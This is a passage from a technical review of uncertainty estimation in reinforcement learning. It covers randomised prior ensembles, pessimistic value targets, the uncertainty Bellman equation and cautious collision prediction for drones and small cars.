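*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which uses 100 members with priors to decide which data to label next, describes the prior scale as a statement of belief: a higher scale means more assumed uncertainty. In the one-dimensional example, scaling the prior by β and adjusting the penalty to match changes the variance after n observations to

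$$\frac{\beta^2}{1 + n\beta^2}.$$

With β = 0.1, the variance is 0.01 before any data, so the members agree almost as closely as if they had no priors. With β = 10, it starts at 100, but a single observation reduces it to 0.99. This suggests erring towards a larger β, since data quickly override even a very wide prior.

Deep networks are more sensitive to β, because f_k has to learn to cancel the prior by gradient descent and rarely does so perfectly. If training removes 95% of a prior whose outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the spread left at familiar states is 0.05 for β = 1 and 0.5 for β = 10. With β = 10, a robot with a fixed uncertainty threshold might stop even in a familiar corridor.

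Q-learning adds a difficulty of its own. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, rearranged the update to show what the trainable network is really learning from. In effect, it receives the altered reward

$$\tilde r = r + \beta\big(\gamma\, p_k(s',a') - p_k(s,a)\big).$$

With γ = 0.95 and β = 10, a step on which the prior's output goes from 0.7 to −0.4 changes the reward by −10.8, which is larger in magnitude than the reward of 10 that Hoel and colleagues' truck received for crossing the intersection. These random terms would not harm exact learning, because along a route they cancel except for the one at the start. In approximate learning, however, they act as noise in the targets, and each update passes some of that noise on to earlier states.

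Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed the leak by training separate networks for the reward and the prior. To test this, they estimated the values of a fixed policy on a cart-and-pole task, where they could check which states the policy rarely visited and how wrong each estimate was. With separate training, the uncertainty identified unfamiliar states better and tracked the actual errors more closely.

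On the pole task, Osband and colleagues found that when β was small, the agent settled early on standing still, which brought neither penalty nor reward. When β was large, the agent took longer to unlearn its priors, but the researchers expected it to succeed eventually.

The right value of β depends on the scale of the rewards and of the random networks' outputs. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by 100, β must grow by the same factor to have the same effect. Osband and colleagues searched for a value on the chains and chose 10. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried values from 1 to 30 and kept the best for each problem. Designers can tune β for exploration this way because the agent's score shows which value works. Tuning it for caution in situations they have no data about is harder.

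### Why the proof does not cover deep networks

The linear proof requires the prediction to be a weighted sum of the parameters, so the exact result does not hold for deep networks, whose outputs are nonlinear in their parameters. Osband and colleagues present the linear case as a sanity check that other methods fail, not as a guarantee for deep learning.

Deep networks become almost linear in their weights when their layers are extremely wide, because each weight barely moves during training and the output changes in proportion to these small changes. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, examined ordinary ensembles and randomised priors in this limit and found that neither gives an exact Bayesian posterior even there.

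The reason lies in how much one input reveals about another. Let K(x, x′) be the covariance between the outputs of a randomly initialised network at two inputs. Let Θ(x, x′) measure how far a training step at x′ moves the output at x. After an infinitely wide network f₀ has trained to convergence on a single point x₁ with target y, its output elsewhere is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\big(f_0(x_1) - y\big).$$

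Bayes' rule has the same form, but it takes the fraction from K, the covariance of the random functions, whereas training takes it from Θ. The two differ because K reflects only the final layer's contribution to Θ, while training also changes the earlier layers. The correction learned at x₁ therefore carries over to other inputs by the wrong amount.

He and colleagues fixed this by adding a different frozen random function, built from the network's own derivatives so that the initial covariance becomes Θ. They proved that, in the wide limit, the resulting ensemble is never more confident than one with ordinary randomised priors. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, the corrected ensembles made over 15% fewer errors than either alternative, but they made about 0.2% more errors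 on the digits. On a harder pair of photograph collections, their confidence was no more reliable than that of the other methods.

In random network distillation, one network learns to copy a frozen random network, and its copying error serves as the uncertainty estimate. This closely resembles a randomised prior without rewards. If every target is zero, f_k has to copy −βp_k, and the sum f_k + βp_k is the copying error. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that for infinitely wide networks the expected squared error matches the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble, up to a constant factor. With a specially constructed random target, the errors follow the exact Bayesian posterior instead. Wahab and colleagues doubt that simple copying is enough for reinforcement learning, because the errors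 are likely to vanish before the agent has explored far.

These theorems apply to networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Because these features change a lot in practical networks, the case for using randomised priors in a robot has to rest on tests.

### Later tests

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that priors made almost no difference to predictions for one input at a time. On artificial classification problems with 100 input dimensions, ensembles with and without priors were statistically indistinguishable from a single network at these predictions. But priors clearly improved joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once. On a collection of photographs, the benefit was larger with 100 ensemble members than with ten.

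A prediction for one outcome uses only the members' average, which helps explain this pattern. In the earlier variance example, all five members of one ensemble predict 0.1, while in the other, four predict 0 and the fifth predicts 0.5. Both ensembles give a collision probability of 0.1 for one attempt. For two collisions in two attempts at the same action, the first gives 0.01 and the second 0.05, because this probability is the average of the members' squared predictions, which depends on how much they disagree. Better joint predictions are therefore evidence of more meaningful disagreement. The evidence is limited, though, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones. When the researchers mislabelled some of the images, the ensemble with priors did hardly better than the plain one, perhaps because random image networks made poor priors for that task.

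A direct test of unfamiliar inputs comes from Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*. The training points formed a ring on a plane, with nothing in the middle, and ten networks of each type learned to predict a value at every point. The entropy-based measure of disagreement, in units called nats, came out as follows:

| Method | In the empty middle | On the ring | Ratio |
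|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| Randomised priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.2 |

Randomised priors nearly doubled the disagreement in the gap but more than doubled it on the ring, so the contrast between the two was slightly weaker than without them. The leftover prior at familiar inputs is a likely cause. If so, a different β would change the numbers. A single artificial problem can't settle the matter, but it does show that disagreement in a gap can increase without making the gap easier to detect.

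Results for exploration have also become more mixed. Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed all rewards from three environments and measured how much of each an agent visited. An ensemble with randomised priors did well in a maze, but with a simulated running robot and on a chain problem of size 50 it was little better than undirected exploration. The chain result seems to contradict the 2018 experiments, but the agent may have had too little time to learn. It had only 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes. Vashishtha found that randomised priors needed about 5,200 episodes at size 20, and if learning time grows as the cube of the chain's size, size 50 would need about 80,000.

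### Designing the prior

Osband and colleagues left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning, and used ordinary random networks, which turn out to be rather simple functions. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Li (2023) plotted the initial Q-values of ten ensemble members with random priors for a state described by one number. Most of the curves were nearly straight lines through zero, and some were close to one another. A nearly straight prior is poor at revealing gaps in the training data, because a trainable network that has cancelled it at a few points on either side of a gap will probably also cancel it in between.

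Weng and Li adjust the priors before training and then freeze them as usual. At randomly chosen states, they push each member's preferences among the actions away from the ensemble's median preference. They also reward curvature and penalise very large outputs, because these would slow training. On three classic control tasks and chains of up to 20 states, agents learned faster with these priors than with random ones. The method needs a way to generate plausible states in advance, which is easy for a cart and a pole but much harder for camera images.

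Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the random network with a sum of m random cosine waves:

$$p(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The offsets b_i are uniform between 0 and 2π, and the frequencies ω_i come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be for the prior's values at them to be nearly unrelated. At distance d, the correlation between those values is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which is 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three. Exact inference from a single noise-free observation would leave 22% of the prior variance at half a length scale from the observation, 63% at one and almost all of it at three. The designer can therefore use ℓ to choose how far from the data the uncertainty should return.

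They tested this on a line with three tight clusters of data. A plain ensemble and one with random-network priors both lost their spread between the clusters, while one with cosine priors kept a spread that grew with distance from the data. Like β, ℓ needs tuning. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it separately for each environment by measuring how well the agent explored, settling on 1 for some and 7.5 for others.

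Vashishtha puts the prior in the data instead of the network. Each network trains on the real records and 50 invented ones, with a random weight on every record. In the ring problem, the invented inputs covered the whole plane and had widely scattered targets, so the networks learned different values in the empty middle. Disagreement there was 1.41 nats, compared with 0.18 on the ring, a much better contrast than in any row of the table. On the chain problem of size 20, a single network trained this way took about 600 episodes. Without the invented records, it did not find the reward in any of ten runs, which confirms that resampling achieves little when every reward is zero.

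The setup of the chain experiment helped its result. The invented rewards all lay between 0 and 1, which made unvisited states look attractive. This helps an agent explore, but a cautious robot would need invented collisions. The invented states also came from a complete list of the grid's cells, and no such list exists for a robot's camera images. The cosine priors have a similar limitation because they assume that the distance between two inputs reflects how alike the situations are. That is reasonable for state measurements such as positions and speeds, but two photographs of the same corridor in different light can differ in every pixel. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested only on such state measurements and leave images to future work.

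## Uncertainty about long-run value and the cost of computing it

A randomised prior makes the members of an ensemble disagree at states where data are missing, but a robot often has to decide before it reaches such a state. Suppose it has driven along a corridor a thousand times but never gone through the door at the end. Networks that predict the next sensor reading would agree throughout the corridor. But if the robot's policy is to go through the door, the Q-value of setting off down the corridor depends on what is behind the door, so the members' Q-values should already differ at the start. Their Q-values should agree if the policy is to turn back at the door.

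Uncertainty about a Q-value has to cover everything the policy will meet later, which makes it harder to estimate. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) calls uncertainty that ignores later steps "myopic". In ordinary prediction, every training target is a measurement, but the target for a Q-value includes a network's estimate of the next state's value. Uncertainty about later states can reach the Q-values of earlier states only through these targets, so whether it does depends on how the algorithm computes them.

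### How squared-error training erases uncertainty

Osband and colleagues proved a lemma about this in their 2018 paper. A system always moves from state s₁ to state s₂ without a reward, and the belief about the value of s₂ is a random variable Y with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y². Leaving discounting aside, the belief about s₁ should be identical. Now let an algorithm represent the value of s₁ by a random variable X with mean μ and variance σ². If it draws X independently of Y, the expected squared error is

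$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2 .$$

Training can change only μ and σ. The error is smallest at μ = μ_Y and σ = 0, so the value estimate for s₁ ends up with no uncertainty, however uncertain the estimate for s₂ is. Better inference doesn't help, because the problem is that the two sides are treated as independent. If each draw of X were paired with its own draw of Y, the error could be zero with σ equal to σ_Y. Osband and colleagues point out that, at the time, most methods that placed a probability distribution over a network's weights, including Monte Carlo dropout, used this squared error in reinforcement learning.

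An ensemble can keep the pairing. Let s₁ be the corridor and s₂ the door, and let three members value the door at 0, 1 and 2. If each trains on its own estimate, they learn to value the corridor at 0, γ and 2γ, so they still disagree. If all three train on the average of their estimates, which is 1, they all value the corridor at γ and the disagreement is gone. With γ = 0.95, the possible targets give these results:

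| Target for the corridor | Members' values for the corridor | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own estimate | 0, 0.95, 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Shared mean | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Shared minimum | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared mean minus one standard deviation | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The shared mean gives the same average value as independent targets, so a designer who checked only the average would not notice the problem. Bootstrapped DQN uses independent targets, with or without randomised priors.

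### Pessimistic targets

Many algorithms share a target across the ensemble to counter overestimation. A controller picks the action with the highest estimated value, and because the estimates are noisy, that value is often too high. The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the controller learns from a fixed dataset and can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. A common remedy is a pessimistic target, such as the ensemble's minimum or its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

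In the corridor example, the pessimistic target in the last row of the table gives a value of 0.17. An ensemble with independent targets gives the same number if the controller deducts one standard deviation at the end, since 0.95 − 0.78 = 0.17. The pessimistic target therefore carries caution about the door back to earlier states by lowering their value, without making the ensemble members disagree there. A robot that compares values would avoid the corridor, but one that refuses actions only when the members disagree would not refuse to enter it.

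Independent and shared targets give different results once networks generalise between inputs. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives both calculations for infinitely wide networks. Independent targets carry each member's error back through the chain and take the standard deviation at the end, so the deduction can never be negative. Shared targets take the standard deviation first and carry the deduction back, and generalisation can reverse its sign. Suppose a network's values follow a roughly straight line in the robot's speed, and pessimism lowers the target by 1 at 2 metres per second and by 5 at 3 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the line then changes by 2 × (−1) − (−5) = +3, so pessimism at the two higher speeds raises the estimated value at the lower one.

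To see how often this happens, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated small random problems with linear models and 25 recorded steps each. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded runs in which learning would diverge. In 221 runs, the shared pessimistic target raised the value of at least one action. Their derivation also shows that, with shared targets, the members' variance is the same after every round of training. This variance reflects how each network extrapolates over a single step and doesn't include uncertainty about later steps.

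They also tested whether disagreement appears in the right places. The state was a position between −1 and 1, the policy always moved 0.1 to the right, and reward came only near the right-hand end. They deleted all data from the middle third. An ensemble of 64 small networks should then be uncertain to the left of the gap, where the policy still has to cross it, and fairly certain to the right. Ensembles with independent targets showed this pattern. But as the researchers widened the networks under the scaling that the infinite-width theory assumes, the pattern faded and the variances became very small. The pattern remained under a different scaling that lets wide networks keep learning new features. So the theory explains how shared targets can fail, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a practical ensemble will disagree.

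The choice of target made a large difference on a standard set of offline tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. The recorded data contain runs along arbitrary paths, so the robot has to join pieces of different runs. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained each ensemble member on its own targets and chose actions by the mean of the members' value estimates minus four or eight standard deviations. On the two largest mazes, an ensemble of 64 scored 73 and 71, and an ensemble of four scored 47 and 58. The best earlier method had scored 40 and 48. When the members shared pessimistic targets, a change of two lines of code, the robot failed completely at both ensemble sizes.

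Even with independent targets, the method needed a separate penalty on actions outside the data when the data came only from an expert, because the ensemble members had no examples of bad actions to learn from. A collision predictor trained only on safe driving has the same problem.

### When the minimum works

Shared pessimistic targets have worked well elsewhere. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) used the lowest estimate from N networks both as the shared target and to choose actions. On 18 datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, this method averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for the leading earlier method, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

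If the members' values scatter like draws from a normal distribution, the expected minimum is roughly

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The multiple of σ is about 0.6 for two networks, 2.25 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks therefore makes the controller more cautious as well as making its estimate more precise. With an explicit multiple of the standard deviation, the designer can set the caution separately.

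On one hopping task the method needed 500 networks, because the members were too alike. An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the Q-values with respect to the action. Members that agree at a recorded action and have the same slope there will also agree about slightly different actions. For a small step k in direction w, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^{\top}\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w .$$

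If the slopes hardly vary in some direction, the ensemble cannot detect a step in that direction. A robot that has recorded only gentle left turns could be confidently wrong about sharper ones. An and colleagues added a training term that penalises members for having similar slopes. On the hopping tasks, this reduced the number of networks from between 200 and 500 to fewer than 50. The average score over the 18 datasets was 85.2. The benefit was greatest where data were scarce. On 5,000 recorded steps of a robotic hand turning a pen, the score rose from 9.5 to 52.1.

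These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ghasemipour and colleagues, who also tried the shared minimum on walking and hopping robots. It matched independent targets with four ensemble members, but with 64 it did much worse on seven of twelve datasets. The two implementations differ in other ways, so the cause isn't clear. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that walking is easier than the mazes because the recorded walking data resemble demonstrations, so a controller can do well by staying close to them. Success on walking tasks is therefore weak evidence that shared targets can handle ignorance about something many steps away.

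Pessimistic targets can also cause harm in familiar situations. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained a controller that decides how long simulated buses should wait at stops so that they don't bunch together. Passenger numbers and travel speeds vary randomly even in states the controller has visited often. With ten networks and a shared minimum as the target, the predicted values were on average 673 below the returns the controller achieved. With a shared mean, the average error was +16, and performance improved in all three runs. The minimum is below the mean unless the networks agree exactly, and these deductions add up over time. With γ = 0.95, a deduction of 1 at every future step lowers a value by 19. Zhang and colleagues caution that their experiments don't show the disagreement to be purely epistemic. A shared mean also has a drawback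 for a robot that relies on disagreement, because it stops epistemic uncertainty about later states from spreading back to earlier ones.

### Treating variance like a reward

Instead of relying on members to carry the uncertainty, an algorithm can calculate how variance travels. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start from a local uncertainty ν(s, a), which measures how poorly the agent knows the reward and the next state for one action. With discounting, the uncertainty u about the Q-value then satisfies

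$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(s',a')\big].$$

This equation has the same form as the one for Q-values, with ν in place of the reward. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². In the corridor example, ν is zero in the corridor and the variance at the door is 0.67, so u in the corridor is 0.60, the square of the standard deviation of 0.78 in the table.

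The equation adds variances, whereas many earlier exploration methods added a bonus based on the standard deviation at each step. Suppose a route has 100 steps and the reward at each is independently uncertain, with a variance of 0.01. Without discounting, the total reward has a variance of 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. Adding the 100 standard deviations of 0.1 gives 10. A robot that added standard deviations would overestimate the uncertainty of long routes and might reject one it had plenty of data on.

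O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that u is an upper bound on the variance a Bayesian would calculate, provided that rewards are bounded, the policy is fixed and the agent never returns to the same state within an episode. They then built an approximate version for deep networks. An ordinary DQN receives a second output that learns to predict u. The local uncertainty comes from the features φ that the network computes just before its last layer:

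$$\nu = \beta^2\, \phi^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \phi ,$$

where the rows of Φ are the features from earlier occasions when the agent took the same action, and β is a scale that the designer sets. If every state had its own separate feature, this would be β² divided by the number of times the agent had tried the action there.

The extra output slowed the processing of game frames by only about 10%, and using u to guide exploration improved on ordinary DQN in 51 of 57 Atari games. But the guarantee does not carry over to the deep version, because the game agent can return to earlier states, its policy keeps changing, and both ν and u are approximations. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore call the deep version a heuristic. It also treats the features as if they were known for certain. The network learns to ignore details that don't affect its score, such as a change of background, which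 focuses exploration on what matters for the game. For a robot, however, an obstacle of a kind that never mattered in training could leave the features, and therefore the uncertainty, unchanged.

### What several networks cost

An ensemble of K separate networks needs K times the memory and arithmetic of one network, though parallel hardware can avoid much of the extra time. In An and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of Q-value networks from the standard two to 500 raised the time for 1,000 training updates from 21 to 44 seconds and memory use from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw a larger slowdown on an older graphics processor. Compared with training one network, training ran at 64% of the speed with four separate networks and 11% with 64. All these networks were small, so the results don't show how much time or memory an ensemble of large image-processing networks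 would need.

Ensembles usually save computation by sharing the lower layers and giving each member a separate head, as bootstrapped DQN did on Atari. The variance across the heads serves as the uncertainty estimate. With this design, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained 64 heads at 88% of single-network speed. However, sharing layers makes the members less independent. If the shared layers turn a glass door and an open doorway into the same features, every head must give the two inputs the same value, and adding more heads will not reveal the confusion.

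Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested two other designs from image classification. In one, the members share each layer's weights, but each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs with its own small vectors. In the other, a single network receives several copies of the input and returns one prediction for each. Both designs again use the spread of the predictions. On the walking tasks, the rescaling design did best of the designs that need less computation. In the mazes, both designs and the shared-layer design failed under most settings. An approximation that works in ordinary prediction can evidently be too rough when values depend on a long chain of other values.

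Training in an ensemble can also make each member learn less well. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks on 55 Atari games. In most games, a single member played worse than an ordinary DQN agent trained on the same amount of data. The members took turns to play, so each generated only a tenth of the data it learned from.

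To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data, with one agent generating 90% of the experience and the other 10%. The agent that generated less did much worse, by about as much as the ensemble members had. Learning from another agent's behaviour is hard because the data seldom include the results of the actions the learner itself prefers.

A majority vote among the members often made up for the loss, but a controller that follows one member at a time gets the weaker policy. Sharing layers or using fewer members made each member better, but it also made their votes more alike and reduced the benefit of voting. Some of the disagreement in such an ensemble may therefore come from members learning poorly from one another's data rather than from a lack of data about the situation. Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by also training each member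 to predict the other members' values, which improved the features it learned.

### Substitutes for an ensemble

Random network distillation avoids training several value networks by measuring uncertainty as the error in copying a frozen random network. The copying task doesn't involve rewards or the policy, so the error measures only how unfamiliar the current input is. It would be low all the way down the corridor, whether or not the robot was heading for the door. The algorithm needs a further step, such as the uncertainty Bellman equation, to turn these errors into uncertainty about Q-values.

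Fitted prior networks use the same idea with a stronger guarantee. In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) draw random functions from a prior, train networks to match them on the data, and base the uncertainty estimate on the remaining mismatch. They proved that this estimate never falls below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. An estimate that is never too low suits a cautious robot, though it may cause needless stops. They designed the method for ordinary supervised learning, so on its own it doesn't pass uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones.

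An epinet is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's features and a random vector, called an index, and its output is added to the large network's prediction. It has a trainable part and a fixed random prior. Training fits the sum to the data for many draws of the index, and the variation in the prediction across indices represents epistemic uncertainty. For Q-values, the target must use the same index as the prediction. Otherwise the target and prediction are independent, and Osband and colleagues' lemma applies. An epinet that relies on the large network's features also misses differences between inputs that those features don't capture, as shared heads do.

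Zanger and colleagues' method, universal value-function uncertainties, builds the long-run view into the copying task. It has a frozen random network g and a trainable network u, and it treats g as if it were the Q-values of some task. The reward that would make this true is

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a').$$

The network u never sees g directly. It learns Q-values from r_g in the usual way, towards the target r_g + γu(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by the policy in question. Where training succeeds, u equals its target, and rearranging gives

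$$u(s,a) - g(s,a) = \gamma\,\big[u(s',a') - g(s',a')\big].$$

The error at one state is thus γ times the error at the next. If the data follow the policy to the end of the episode, the last step has no next state, so the error is zero there and at every earlier step. If the data stop covering the policy at the door, u keeps an arbitrary value there, and the error spreads back along the corridor. With γ = 0.95, an error of 1 at the door becomes 0.95 one step earlier and 0.60 ten steps earlier. Differences between members with independent targets spread back in the same way. The squared error serves as the uncertainty estimate.

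Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-value networks. The error is halved because it is the difference between two random functions. The equality holds on average, but a single copy gives a very noisy estimate. They also proved that M copies are exactly as informative as M + 1 ensemble members, so one copy is as good as an ensemble of two, whose variance estimate has a relative standard error of 141%. In practice, the method therefore uses many heads on shared layers.

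They tested it on a task that required the agent to refuse. The agent moves through a grid with four coloured doors and has to open the door of a given colour. It learned from recordings of a player who was expert in most situations but systematically failed in some, for example with doors in the north wall. Before starting, the agent could reject some of the colours, and then it received one of the others. Most combinations of task and layout appeared in the recordings, so the novelty of the starting position was not enough to show which colours to refuse. The average returns were:

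| Method | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN with random refusals | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| 3 networks with randomised priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| 15 networks with randomised priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| 35 networks with randomised priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

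The new method performed about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks, with much less computation. Increasing the ensemble from three networks to 15 greatly improved its decisions about which tasks to refuse, so a very small ensemble may be a poor basis for those decisions.

This saving has drawbacks. The network u learns only from the invented reward, so its error shows whether the data determine the long-run value, but not whether the unknown outcome is likely to be a collision or just a delay. The size of the error also depends on the random network g, so a designer has to rescale it to express it in units of the real reward. The network also needs a description of the policy as an input, which is simple to provide when the policy is "open the red door" but harder when a robot's policy comes from millions of training steps. The evidence so far comes from grid worlds, where a wrong decision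 only reduces the agent's reward.

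## Planning with an uncertain collision predictor

A wrong decision can wreck a physical robot, yet a robot has to hit things to learn which situations lead to collisions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot move slowly wherever its predictions are uncertain, so that its early collisions are gentle, and speed up where its predictions have become reliable.

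The controller uses a collision predictor instead of Q-values. The predictor learns from recorded outcomes, which show whether the robot hit something within the next second or two, so uncertainty doesn't have to propagate back from later estimates. The drawback is that the planner doesn't account for collisions after that.

### Scoring planned actions

The predictor takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs a collision probability. For a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, the image has only 16 × 16 grey pixels and each action is a velocity command. The network is also small, with two layers of 40 units. To train it, Kahn and colleagues cut the robot's past trips into short stretches and label each stretch 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't.

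Kahn and colleagues train several collision-prediction networks with both bootstrapping and dropout, and estimate uncertainty from the spread of all the networks' dropout predictions. A robot has time to run only a few networks, so dropout is useful because it adds variation with little extra computation. However, they note that dropout underestimates the uncertainty.

Model predictive control turns the predictions into actions. The quadrotor's planner chooses from a fixed list of 190 straight flights that differ in direction and speed. At each step, it calculates a cost for every flight, carries out the first action of the one with the lowest cost, takes a new image and plans again. After each round of trips, the networks retrain on all the data collected so far.

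### A cautious probability

Just before its last operation, each network has computed a score f, which can be any number. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −4 gives 0.018. Instead of converting the mean score directly, the planner first adds a multiple λ of the standard deviation:

$$\tilde P = L\big(\mathrm{mean}(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(f)\big).$$

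Suppose the mean score is −4 and λ is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the risk-averse estimate is L(−3.5), or about 0.03. With a standard deviation of 4, it is L(0), so the planner treats the probability of a collision as 0.5, although the mean score corresponds to a probability of less than 0.02.

The planner has to add the spread before applying L. L is almost flat for large negative scores, so applying it first would remove most of the disagreement between networks when the average prediction looks safe. Suppose two networks score an action at −12 and −4, so the mean is −8 and the standard deviation is 4. With λ = 2, the estimate is L(0), or 0.5. Converting the scores first would give probabilities of 0.000006 and 0.018. Their mean and standard deviation are both about 0.009, so adding two standard deviations would give only 0.027.

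The cost of a planned sequence combines the estimate with the robot's speed v:

$$\text{cost} = \text{task cost} + \tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,v^2 .$$

The task cost measures how far the robot is from doing its job, such as flying forward at a set speed, and λ_coll sets the weight of the collision penalty. Because the speed is squared, a collision at 1 metre per second carries four times the penalty of one at 0.5 metres per second.

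A simplified case shows how uncertainty slows the robot. Let the task cost be the squared difference between the robot's speed and a target of 1.6 metres per second, let λ_coll be 10, and let the collision estimate be the same at every speed. The cost is then lowest at v = 1.6/(1 + 10P̃). With a mean score of −4 and λ = 1, the planner makes these choices:

| Standard deviation of the scores | Risk-averse estimate | Chosen speed (m/s) |
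|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

A planner that ignored the spread would fly at 1.36 metres per second in all four cases. Even when the estimate is 1, the best speed is 0.15 metres per second, so the robot keeps moving slowly. This suits a robot that is still learning, because a slow collision gives it a labelled example, and it would never learn which uncertain actions were safe if it avoided them all.

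### Crashes in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, the quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second in a space with a single pillar. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks and ran each setting five times. With λ = 0, the quadrotor came close to its target speed but had fast crashes during training. Larger values of λ led to fewer and slower crashes but also slowed learning, and with the largest values the quadrotor never reached the best task performance.

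Anything that slows a robot down will reduce fast crashes, so this result alone doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate is informative. As a control, the researchers replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 didn't make the quadrotor safer and made it worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but substantially worse at its task. Adding 100 to any plausible score brings L to almost exactly 1, so the planner presumably treated open air and the pillar alike. No constant matched the spread's trade-off between safety and task performance, which is good evidence that the spread depended on what was in front of the robot.

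Raising λ_coll without using the spread didn't reduce crashes either, probably because a tenfold increase in the collision penalty changes little if the networks predict a collision probability near zero.

The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second, again using only its camera. It could run only five networks fast enough, so its estimate of the spread was less precise than in simulation. Training began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, so the networks started with examples of both outcomes. The pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision.

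Over five runs per setting, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at higher speeds. But it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was still worse. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the planner can settle on a poor strategy because it doesn't explicitly explore for better ones. They also suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been too high, which would leave the robot "perpetually scared". Because the constant-penalty control was run only in simulation, the hardware results don't show how much of the reduction in collisions came from flying more slowly everywhere.

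The last robot was a one-tenth-scale car that had to drive at 1.2 metres per second in any direction without hitting an obstacle or the side walls. It used five networks and no human demonstrations, and switches on its front registered collisions. Each run lasted about 15 minutes. With λ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with λ = 0, and it drove about as fast. Both versions ended up completing almost 70% of their attempts without a collision.

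The car result is weak evidence because it comes from only two runs per setting. Judging from the design, each setting had about 400 attempts. If 100 attempts had ended in fast crashes without the uncertainty term and 87 with it, the difference would be about one standard deviation, even if all attempts were independent. Attempts within a run share the same networks, so the real uncertainty in the difference is larger.

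Later flying robots kept the basic design but needed less computation. *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (2022) applies dropout only in the part of the network that processes the image, so the planner can process the image a few times and reuse the results for every candidate flight. The planner also gives more weight to collisions the network predicts will happen sooner. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) uses compressed depth images and an ensemble to score a fixed set of flights 30 times a second.

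### Steering around pedestrians

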